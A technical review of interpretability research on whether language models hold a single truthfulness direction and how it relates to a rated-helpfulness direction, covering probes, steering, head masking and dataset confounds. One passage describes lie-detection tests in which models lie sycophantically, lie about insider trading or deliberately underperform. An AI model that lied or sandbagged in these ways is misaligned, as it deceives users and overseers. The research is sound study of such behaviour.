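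They also tried turning the detection direction 15° towards refusal. On 30 questions with plausible-sounding invented facts, refusals rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. It is unclear how much the rotation contributed, because they did not report results for the unrotated direction on those questions. In a preliminary test with 20 other questions, the unrotated direction did almost as well as the rotated one (85% against 90%).

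Other work also finds that a direction can be useful for detection but poor for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 for steering, while the average of four separate probes scored 0.530. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that steering with a truth direction that worked across many kinds of statement slightly worsened the model's answers.

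The gap does not appear in every case. For directions meant to make a model more compassionate or honest, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 between the difference in means and a logistic-regression probe, except for honesty in a Qwen model, where the cosine was 0.80. Strong regularisation, a common setting that keeps a probe's weights small, pushes a probe towards the difference in means, so differences in probe training may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In Pan and colleagues' main test, probe directions steered about as well as the contrast directions despite being nearly orthogonal to them, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. Steering along the probes increased the intended emphasis in 55.5% of comparisons, against 55.2% for the uncorrected contrast directions, although Pan and colleagues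 describe the probe directions as causally inert.

Other geometric measures have been no better at predicting whether steering will work. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative activations were and how well steering worked. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors extracted from different datasets for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had moderate cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour. The cosine between two such vectors cannot show whether they interfere, because neither changes the property it is supposed to control. Comparing truthfulness with helpfulness therefore requires first showing that each direction works on its own. It also requires random vectors of the same length as a control,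 which *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses for directions that change which language a model writes in.

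## Is truthfulness one direction or many?

The angle between a helpfulness direction and a truth direction means little unless the truth direction stays roughly the same across datasets. Early experiments on simple factual statements suggested that it does, but later experiments found that it changes with the kind of statement, the layer, the prompt and the extraction method.

### The case for a general direction

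Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using short, uncontroversial statements in several unrelated formats, including the locations of cities, translations of Spanish words and comparisons of two numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Wording does not explain this transfer, because a classifier given only the words of the same statements scores 0.49, which is chance, while the probes score 0.97 (*How High Is 0.6?*, 2026).

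The models represent something about truth beyond plausibility. The probes could have been detecting plausible text, since true statements are usually more probable than false ones, but this pattern can fail when a statement is negated. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model rates "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained separate probes on non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings, and these did worse than chance on datasets where the true statements were the improbable ones.

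They also tested whether the models use the direction. They showed a model a false translation, added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the statement, and asked for the label TRUE or FALSE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels the false statement true as confidently as it does a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the difference-in-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. Subtracting it from the activations for true statements scored 0.97.

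One control weakens this result. The difference in means between likely and unlikely text, which has nothing to do with facts, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the translations, so some of the effect may come from plausibility. The test also measures how a model labels someone else's statement, not whether it answers questions correctly. Because every statement was uncontroversial, the experiments cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", which differ on TruthfulQA's questions.

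### Negation, layers and prompts

Even in these experiments, the directions did not always agree. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a probe trained on the first kind scored only 0.07 on the second, so it got nearly every statement backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model the score was 0.55, which means the reversal was gone but the probe still did not transfer reliably.

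Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained similar failures on negated statements with two directions. The activation moves along a general direction G according to whether the statement is true. It also moves along a polarity-sensitive direction P, which reverses when the statement contains "not". If the two movements have sizes g and p, and G and P are orthogonal with length 1, then the direction from false to true is

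gG + pP for affirmative statements, and gG − pP for negated ones.

The cosine between these two directions is (g² − p²) / (g² + p²). It is −1 if only the polarity-sensitive part is present, 0 if the parts are equally large, and 1 if only the general part is present.

The balance between the general and polarity-sensitive directions depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10%, which implies a cosine of roughly −0.6 between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, each accounted for about 33%, which implies a cosine of 0. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated.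 Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in Llama 2, where the directions for cities and negated cities were first opposite, then orthogonal and finally aligned.

A layer can be unsuitable even if a probe there is highly accurate on the format it was trained on. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but up to layer 10 it ranked nearly all negated statements the wrong way round.

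The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues presented each statement either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions from the two versions were almost orthogonal, although different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. The direction also changed with difficulty. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same task with five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but along another direction. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the gap. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters.

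These results complicate any comparison with helpfulness, because people rate the helpfulness of answers in a conversation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that a probe trained on factual statements without chat formatting can struggle to generalise to chat settings.

### The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis

By 2025 the literature seemed contradictory. Some probes transferred widely, while others failed on closely related tasks or had nearly orthogonal directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argued that both findings could be correct. They hypothesized a truthfulness spectrum, in which a model contains truth directions ranging from ones that work on all kinds of statement to ones that work on only one.

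They tested it with five types of truth and two kinds of lying.

| Dataset | What counts as untruthful |
|---|---|
| Definitional | Saying that a triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Saying that humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | Saying that 99 is less than 90 |
| Fictional | Saying that Captain America's real name is Tony Stark |
| Ethical | Giving the wrong verdict on whether an action is wrong |
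| Sycophantic lying | Dropping an earlier answer to match the one an expert user prefers |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Making a true statement after an instruction to play a dishonest person |

The first four datasets have about 1,200 statements each, half of them true, and the ethical one has 4,000 examples. The team also used three existing tests in which a model lies in its own words. The model lies about insider trading in one, misrepresents its abilities by deliberately underperforming in another, and lies while playing a role in the third. The team averaged Llama-3.3-70B's activations at layer 33 over each answer, trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on all the others.

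Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes also transferred well among the five types of truth (0.99 from definitional to empirical statements) and to some of the three existing tests. But they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, as did probes from earlier studies.

The ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer, compared with 98% for the Mahalanobis cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to 0 for most pairs of probes, including the definitional and empirical pair, which transferred almost perfectly.

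### Why the probes fail on two kinds of lying

Part of the failure on expectation-inverted lying comes from the labels. Since a true statement counts as a lie in this dataset, a probe that perfectly detected literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly detected whether the model was answering as expected would have an AUROC of 1, but the actual result was near 0.55. A probe trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it had partly learned to recognise literal falsehood. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cautions that a score below chance does not by itself show that a model no longer represents the truth.

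Sycophantic lying is a harder case for a general direction. The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions to get its own answers, then asked again with a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular option. The model agrees with the expert in both examples of a pair, but only one of these responses contradicts its original answer. A probe therefore has to detect a departure from what the model represents as true, since agreement doesn't distinguish the two examples. This tests honesty in the strict sense, although the results were similar when the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

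Ying and colleagues trace the failure to post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the pretrained versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.59 and 0.62. The Qwen models showed the same drop only when the probes were much more strongly regularised, so the drop depends partly on how one trains the probe. Even 0.74 is weak transfer, so the probes already transferred poorly before post-training made it worse.

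### What joint training recovers

A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist but that training on one dataset fails to find them. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had reported similar results. By Ying and colleagues' account, its probes lost about 25% accuracy on other datasets when trained on one, but transferred robustly when trained on more than 40.

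But a probe can classify every dataset accurately without detecting anything that the datasets share. Suppose the first number in an activation records whether a definition is true and is constant in the sycophancy data, while the second records whether the model is being sycophantic and is constant in the definitions. The direction (1, 1) then classifies both datasets perfectly, although the model uses two unrelated features. The expectation-inverted labels reverse literal truth, so a probe that succeeds both on them and on ordinary facts must be detecting something other than literal truth.

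Removal tests give better evidence of shared structure. The researchers repeatedly removed the joint direction and retrained, finding five mutually orthogonal directions that were all highly accurate across the datasets. In the two-number example, the second round would fail because the only remaining direction, (1, −1), points towards truth in one dataset and away from it in the other. The real model must therefore contain more shared features, or more copies of the separate ones, than the example does.

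After the team had removed the broad directions, they found others that were accurate on one dataset and close to chance on the rest. When everything a linear probe could use about one type of truth was erased, probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but they transferred to some types and failed on others, depending on which type had been erased. The types of truth thus seem to use partly overlapping sets of directions. When Ying and colleagues fitted a model of this sharing, it assigned most of its capacity to subspaces shared by three to six datasets. However, the fitting procedure penalizes each subspace only once, however many datasets use it, so it has a built-in bias towards sharing.

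### Steering with general and specific directions

A general direction that detects truth may still fail to steer a model toward true answers. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

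Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5% with the specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. The specific directions mostly worked by making wrong answers less likely. They helped most, by about 0.10, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and did very little where it favoured the wrong one, so they rarely corrected an error.

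The general direction may do badly because the test used only factual questions. These resemble the data behind many of the specific directions, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that a probe can find but the model does not use. Neither explanation contradicts the larger effects Marks and Tegmark found, because those were effects on how a model labelled a statement it was given. The newer test is more relevant to making a model's answers truer, and its effects are small.

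### How far extraction methods agree

Different methods can give different directions even with the same dataset and layer. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) compared four methods for finding a truthfulness direction in Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The difference in means and two variants of it, which rescale each pair's activation difference before adding them up, gave closely matching directions, especially from the middle layers onwards. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, agreed with the other three much less.

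The three formulas are nearly the same, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Nguyen and Leng did not include logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe. They also extracted the truthfulness directions from only six questions. One asks for the square root of banana and has "I have no comment" as its truthful answer, so the directions may partly encode abstention. The disagreement with principal component analysis hardly affected detection. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, one of the rescaled methods beat principal component analysis by only 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points across three model sizes.

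The method used to find a direction can matter a great deal for steering. In Marks and Tegmark's 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true, while the logistic-regression direction from the same statements about cities and their negations scored 0.33. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 0.81 and 0.61. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* found that two deception directions from the same data and model could have opposite effects. On one set of scenarios, strengthening the difference-in-means direction made Llama-3.1-8B slightly more likely to judge a transcript deceptive, while strengthening the logistic-regression direction made it slightly less likely.

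*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compared directions for a property related to truthfulness, whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. It built two difference-in-means directions from different kinds of examples. Their cosine similarity was 0.80 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, 0.26 in a 4-billion-parameter one and −0.01 in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Directions found by optimisation were almost orthogonal to both in all three models.

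Disagreement of this size leaves the overlap with helpfulness largely open. Suppose a helpfulness direction has cosine c with one estimate of the truth direction, and the two truth estimates have cosine r with each other. The cosine between helpfulness and the second estimate must then lie between

cr − √((1 − c²)(1 − r²)) and cr + √((1 − c²)(1 − r²)).

With c = 0.18 and r = 0.80, the range is −0.45 to 0.73. With r = 0.26, it is −0.90 to almost 1. If the difference between the two truth estimates is unrelated to helpfulness, the likely value is cr, which is 0.14 in the first example and 0.05 in the second. But the difference may well be related to helpfulness. If one set of truthful examples contains more abstentions or longer answers than the other, the two estimates will differ along features that also affect how helpful an answer seems.

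A claim that helpfulness and truthfulness overlap therefore has to name the dataset, layer and extraction method behind each direction, and preferably the prompt format too. Without these details, a statement such as "truthfulness has a cosine of 0.18 with helpfulness" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which directions were compared. The dataset deserves the most scrutiny, since a direction taken from bare statements about cities would have to separate true from false answers in the conversations that people rate before it could support such a claim.

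## Does the direction for rated helpfulness overlap with the direction for truthfulness?

The most direct evidence suggests that the directions for rated helpfulness and truthfulness overlap only slightly. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extracted both directions from the same attention heads in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average angle between them was 79° to 84°, so they were nearly orthogonal but slightly aligned. The two properties shared many heads, however. The datasets used to extract the directions differ in ways that could have made the angle too large or too small.

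### Finding the heads

Ma and colleagues looked for six properties in six open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. For truthfulness, which they call honesty, they used TruthfulQA's questions with their true and false reference answers. For helpfulness they used HelpSteer2, counting answers with a score of 4 as helpful and those with a score of 0 or 1 as unhelpful, and leaving out the rest. For harmlessness they used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two replies.

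As in Inference-Time Intervention, they trained a linear probe on each attention head and ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on test examples. The best heads for truthfulness and helpfulness were mostly in the middle layers. For most of their analysis, they selected the top 15% of heads for each property, about 154 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

This cut-off is lenient. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of heads were more than 80% accurate on either property, so at least four fifths of the selected heads fell short of that. Still, the ranking for helpfulness seems stable. When Ma and colleagues counted only answers with a score of 0 as unhelpful, the new head scores correlated at 0.81 with the old ones.

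### Shared heads and shared directions

For every head in the top 15% for two properties, Ma and colleagues measured the angle between the two difference-in-means directions.

| Model | Heads shared by truthfulness and helpfulness | Truthfulness and helpfulness | Cosine of that angle | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Truthfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89 of about 154 | 83.5° | 0.11 | 63.8° | 93.8° |
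| Llama-3.2-3B | 53 of about 101 | 83.1° | 0.12 | 65.9° | 94.4° |
| Qwen3-8B | 117 of about 173 | 79.8° | 0.18 | 71.7° | 87.2° |
| Qwen3-4B | 106 of about 173 | 79.0° | 0.19 | 69.1° | 88.6° |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 154 heads selected for truthfulness and the 154 selected for helpfulness have 89 in common. Two random selections of 154 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 23. Across the four models, the overlap is 3.5 to 4.5 times what would be expected by chance, so a head that is good for reading one property is often good for reading the other.

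But the number of heads two properties share is weak evidence of how similar their directions are. Helpfulness and harmlessness have the most similar directions in every model, yet they share the fewest heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness and harmlessness share the most heads (95), but their directions point slightly away from each other. Some heads may gather so much information about the whole answer that a probe can read almost any property from them. Suppose a head's activation has two numbers, the first recording truth and the second helpfulness. The head would rank highly for both properties, although their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal.

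All four models have 128-dimensional heads. In a single head, the angle between two random directions varies around 90° with a standard deviation of about 5°, so 83.5° would be unremarkable. An average over 89 heads is much less noisy. The angles in Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 10.2°, so the average has a standard error of 1.1° and is six standard errors below 90°. In the Qwen models, the average is more than nine standard errors below. These figures overstate the certainty because they treat the heads as independent, when all the directions come from the same two sets of texts. Still, random directions would be equally likely to give an average above or below 90°, and the average is below 90° in all four models.

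The angle also varies widely across the shared heads. If the angles follow a bell curve, the two directions are slightly opposed in 14% to 26% of these heads, depending on the model.

The paper's main text gives helpfulness and truthfulness as the pair closest to orthogonal, but its appendix gives harmlessness and truthfulness. The measurements support the appendix in all four models. Helpfulness and truthfulness are more alike than harmlessness and truthfulness, but much less alike than helpfulness and harmlessness.

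Differences between the texts may explain part of that ordering. HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 contain replies to users, many of them long, whereas TruthfulQA contains short reference answers to trick questions. Ma and colleagues also don't report the cosine between two estimates of the same direction. If it were 0.65, as it was for anger in the study of a speech model, correcting for that disagreement would raise the cosine between helpfulness and truthfulness from 0.11–0.19 to 0.17–0.29.

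Two directions can interfere even if their cosine is near zero. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy and deference. No two vectors had a cosine above 0.086, but steering for one trait still changed others.

### Directions from instructions

A second study, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), compared honesty with helpfulness using system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) instead of rated or fact-checked answers. For each trait, five prompts called for it and five called for its opposite. The researchers combined every prompt with the same 30 questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and stored the activation just before each answer began. Each trait's direction was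 the difference between the mean activations for its two sets of prompts. The honesty and helpfulness directions had a positive cosine in all four models.

The models had not yet written anything at that point, so the truth of an answer could not have affected the activations. The cosine could be positive simply because instructions to be honest and instructions to be helpful both describe a good assistant. The directions also depend on how the prompts are worded. When Nghiem and colleagues had another model paraphrase the prompts, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the originals, and the lowest was 0.65.

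They also tracked these directions during fine-tuning. Training on four datasets, including one of bad medical advice, moved the models' activations mainly along a single axis, and both helpfulness and honesty declined along it. But in Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary maths problems moved the activations in almost the same direction, though less far. The joint decline therefore does not by itself show that a model has become less honest or less helpful.

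### Masking heads

Ma and colleagues masked the selected heads to test whether a model depends on them, which an angle describing the activations can't show. They multiplied the heads' output by a number close to zero, such as 0.001. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen heads. Another model, Qwen3-30B, judged each answer, and the table shows the share judged truthful or helpful.

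| Model | Truthful: unmasked | Random heads masked | Truthfulness heads masked | Helpful: unmasked | Random heads masked | Helpfulness heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
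| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

In all six models, masking the selected heads lowered both helpfulness and truthfulness more than masking random heads did, and every difference was statistically significant over five random draws. Masking random heads still lowered truthfulness by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, so only about 27 points of the 47-point fall are specific to the truthfulness heads. For helpfulness, about 43 of the 51 points lost are specific to the helpfulness heads.

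The heads' contribution is less clear. Masking may simply have produced more garbled answers, which are neither true nor helpful. When Ma and colleagues masked the top 10% of helpfulness heads in Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and when they masked the top 15%, it fell to 0.34. Masking the last third of these heads lowered helpfulness more than twice as much as masking the first two thirds, even though the probes had ranked the last third lower. One explanation is that the model can compensate for some missing heads but breaks down when it loses too many.

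Ma and colleagues checked for general damage by measuring how well the models predicted ordinary text. The results were identical to two decimal places whether they masked no heads, selected heads or random heads. Random masking that lowers truthfulness by 20 points should have had at least some effect on prediction, so the masking may not have been active in this test. A stronger control would draw the random heads from the same middle layers as the selected ones.

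They then masked the heads for one property and scored the model on another, again in Llama-3.1-8B. Masking a property's own heads usually hurt its score the most, but masking the heads for truthfulness, helpfulness or harmlessness also affected the other two. They attribute this to the shared heads. The counts support this explanation, since masking the helpfulness heads also masks 58% of the truthfulness heads.

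This happens regardless of the angle between the directions. In the two-number head above, masking erases both truth and helpfulness, while steering along (1, 0) changes only truth. The cross-effects of masking are therefore evidence that truth and helpfulness share heads, but they cannot show that the two share a direction.

### Steering both at once

To steer for several properties together, Ma and colleagues added their directions in each head,

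d = λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λ_K d_K

and applied the sum with a strength of α · σ, as in Inference-Time Intervention. Here K is the number of properties and the weights λ control how much each one counts. The main experiments used equal weights of 1/K.

Equal weights produce unequal effects. Suppose each direction has length 1 and is the gradient of its property's score, as in the simplest first-order model. At the average angles for Llama-3.1-8B, one unit of an equal mix of the three directions would raise truthfulness by 0.35, harmlessness by 0.46 and helpfulness by 0.52. Truthfulness gains least because the other two directions reinforce each other. The formula also doesn't rescale the directions to the same length, so a property with a large difference in means would dominate the mix.

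The paper includes a theorem according to which such a mix improves every property. For small steps, the change in the score for property j is approximately

λ_j c_j + the sum of λ_k ε_jk over all other properties k

where c_j is the effect of property j's own direction and ε_jk is the side effect of steering for property k. The first term is positive by assumption. If the side effects are small enough, the total is positive too.

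Side effects are small under the assumption of "weak coupling", which is that two properties share few heads and that their gradients on shared heads don't strongly oppose each other. The first condition is a problem for truthfulness and helpfulness, which share 52% to 68% of their selected heads. The measured angles are consistent with the second, although they are angles between differences in means, not gradients. For this pair, the case for improving both together depends on the slight positive cosine, not on separate heads.

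Small side effects also don't guarantee that steering for both properties will improve both. Suppose each unit of steering for helpfulness lowers truthfulness by 0.2, while each unit of steering for truthfulness raises it by 1. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% truthfulness then changes truthfulness by 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08. The theorem as stated also allows a weight of zero, in which case a property changes only through the side effects of steering for the other.

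Ma and colleagues also claim that changing the weights moves a model along or near the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where one property can improve only if another gets worse. The theorem does not support this, because it compares the steered model only with the unsteered model, not with models steered in other ways.

They tested joint steering on 200 questions from each of two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

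| Model | BeaverTails: truthful | BeaverTails: helpful | HH-RLHF: truthful | HH-RLHF: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.68 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.62 → 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.74 → 0.82 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
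| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.63 → 0.71 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.72 → 0.74 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.56 → 0.63 | 0.50 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.53 |

Both properties improved in nine of the twelve cases, which is encouraging, but most of the individual changes are within sampling error. With 200 questions, a score of 0.62 has a standard error of 3.4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from −3 to +15 points for Llama-3.1-8B's 6-point gain in helpfulness on BeaverTails, and from −14 to +6 points for its 4-point loss on HH-RLHF.

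This calculation treats the steered and unsteered answers as independent, although they respond to the same questions. A paired comparison could be more precise, depending on how many verdicts changed. A gain of 6 points is a net change of 12 answers. If 12 answers became helpful and none became unhelpful, the gain would be clearly significant. If 26 became helpful and 14 became unhelpful, the gain would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. Ma and colleagues don't report these counts.

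The samples may also have been smaller than 200. The main results contain 48 scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B across all six properties, and every score is a multiple of 0.02. This would always happen with samples of 50 questions but would be very unlikely with samples of 200. With 50 questions, the margin of error on the 6-point gain would be about 19 points.

The results at different steering strengths are hard to reconcile with the theorem. The theorem covers small steps, so weak steering should be the safest. But on BeaverTails, Qwen3-8B's truthfulness fell from 0.68 to 0.60 at α = 0.3 and to 0.62 at α = 0.5, then rose to 0.70 at α = 1.0. Across both datasets and the two 8-billion-parameter models, both truthfulness and helpfulness improved in two of eight cases at the weaker settings and in three of four at α = 1.0, the setting that matches the main results.

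Repeated runs are somewhat more reassuring. Over five runs with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, joint steering raised average helpfulness and truthfulness in both models, but only the gain in Llama-3.2-3B's helpfulness, from 58% to 65%, was more than twice its standard error.

The scoring makes all of these results less certain. The judge's prompts, as printed, include the answer but not the question, and it is often impossible to tell whether an answer is helpful without the question. On 50 answers, the judge's verdicts on truthfulness agreed moderately with a human annotator's (Cohen's κ of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The paper reports no human check for helpfulness.

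Another uncertainty is that the heads that give the most accurate probes for a property may not be the best ones for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker advise against reusing probe directions for steering without checking how well they steer. Ma and colleagues steered with differences in means instead, but they still chose which heads to steer by probe accuracy.

### Correct answers get higher helpfulness ratings

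The angles between the directions are hard to interpret, mainly because people rate correct answers as more helpful, so a "helpfulness" direction from HelpSteer2 may be partly or mostly a correctness direction.

The two ratings correlate at 0.943 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.853 in the first version of the dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), released about seven months earlier. *HelpSteer2* suggests that stronger models may explain the rise. Cleaner ratings could also contribute, since the first version had only one annotator per answer and random errors weaken correlations.

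*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a follow-up to HelpSteer2 in which annotators compared answers directly, told them to rate factually correct answers above incorrect ones and to search the internet when unsure. The link between correctness and preference in this data therefore partly reflects the instructions rather than what people find helpful.

Annotators may also let their judgement of one attribute influence their judgement of another. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to work by Thorndike in 1920. HelpSteer2's ratings may show this effect, because the same people scored helpfulness and correctness. After filtering, Wang and colleagues measured an agreement between annotators of 0.79 on each attribute, which gives an average of three ratings a reliability of roughly 0.92. If the errors in the two attributes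 were independent, the correlation between the two attributes could not exceed 0.92, but it is 0.943. Some errors are therefore probably shared, so that an annotator who overrates an answer's helpfulness also overrates its correctness. This is weak evidence, because the excess is small and the agreement measure only approximates reliability.

HelpSteer2 contains few answers that are helpful but incorrect, or correct but unhelpful. The difference between the helpfulness and correctness scores has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points on the five-point scale, so a gap of two points would be more than four standard deviations from the average. By linear extrapolation, the answers that Ma and colleagues counted as helpful should have an average correctness of about 4, and the ones they counted as unhelpful should average between 0.3 and 1.2. Comparing their helpful and unhelpful answers therefore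 also compares correct answers with incorrect ones.

A simple example shows how much overlap this should create. Suppose a language model stores correctness and helpfulness as the first and second numbers of an activation, each of which is 1 or −1, with a correlation of 0.943 in the data. Sorting the answers by helpfulness produces two groups whose means differ by 2 in the second number and by 2 × 0.943 = 1.89 in the first. The difference in means is (1.89, 2), which is only 47° from the correctness direction, (1, 0). This overlap comes entirely from the correlation between the labels, because the model stores the two properties separately.

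Ma and colleagues found angles of 79° to 84°, which is much less overlap than the confound predicts. A likely explanation is that their truthfulness direction differs from the direction along which HelpSteer2's answers vary in correctness, so the angles don't show that helpfulness and correctness are separate in the models they studied. TruthfulQA tests whether an answer repeats a popular misconception, while HelpSteer2's correctness scores also penalise leaving out part of the task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that truth directions from different datasets can be almost orthogonal even when both detect truth well. TruthfulQA also counts "I have no comment" as true, which could push its direction away from helpfulness.

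Computing a correctness direction from HelpSteer2 would help to decide between these explanations. The dataset includes correctness ratings, but Ma and colleagues used only those for helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A correctness direction from the same answers would probably lie close to the helpfulness direction. If it were as far from the TruthfulQA direction as the helpfulness direction is, the reported angle would mostly reflect the difference between the datasets.

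### What a controlled dataset would need

A fair comparison needs both true answers that are unhelpful and false answers that seem helpful, and both kinds exist. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) examined 100 failed attempts by people and a model-based agent to follow the least helpful of a set of plans for maths and trivia problems. Most failures came from poor execution of valid plans, not from faulty steps.

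By contrast, *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) found that people often preferred false answers to admissions of ignorance. The study showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT responses about events too recent for the model to know. In each pair, one response admitted not knowing and the other gave a false answer. Although participants knew that one of the two was false, they preferred the false answer in 247 of 355 choices (70%). In a second experiment, participants had to judge whether a sentence from the response they chose was true, and 68% of choices still favoured the false answer. Both experiments measured preferences, not ratings of helpfulness, and participants said that accuracy mattered more to them than confidence.

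In such pairs, the correlation between being true and being preferred is −0.39. Under the same two-number model, a preference direction extracted from them would be 111° from the truth direction, compared with 47° for HelpSteer2. A researcher could therefore find that the "helpfulness" direction points partly toward truth or partly away from it, depending only on which answers the dataset contains.

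A dataset with all four combinations for every question would remove this problem. One question might be how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk.

| | Helpful if its facts were right | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| True | A: "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." | B: "Longer than for a runny yolk." |
| False | C: "About two minutes, then cool it in cold water." | D: "Less time than for a runny yolk." |

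If A, B, C and D stand for the average activations of the four kinds of answer, the two directions are

truthfulness = (A + B − C − D) / 2 and helpfulness = (A + C − B − D) / 2.

Each direction comes from comparing groups that are balanced on the other property. In the two-number model, the directions are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are exactly 90° apart. Any overlap in a real model would then have to come from the model or from some other difference between the answers.

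The unhelpful answers above are shorter, so the helpfulness direction would partly encode length unless the dataset also included long answers that don't help. Confidence and tone would also have to match across the four groups. To limit the halo effect, different people should check the facts and rate helpfulness. The helpfulness raters should be told to assume the facts are right, because otherwise anyone who knows how to cook an egg will mark C as unhelpful.

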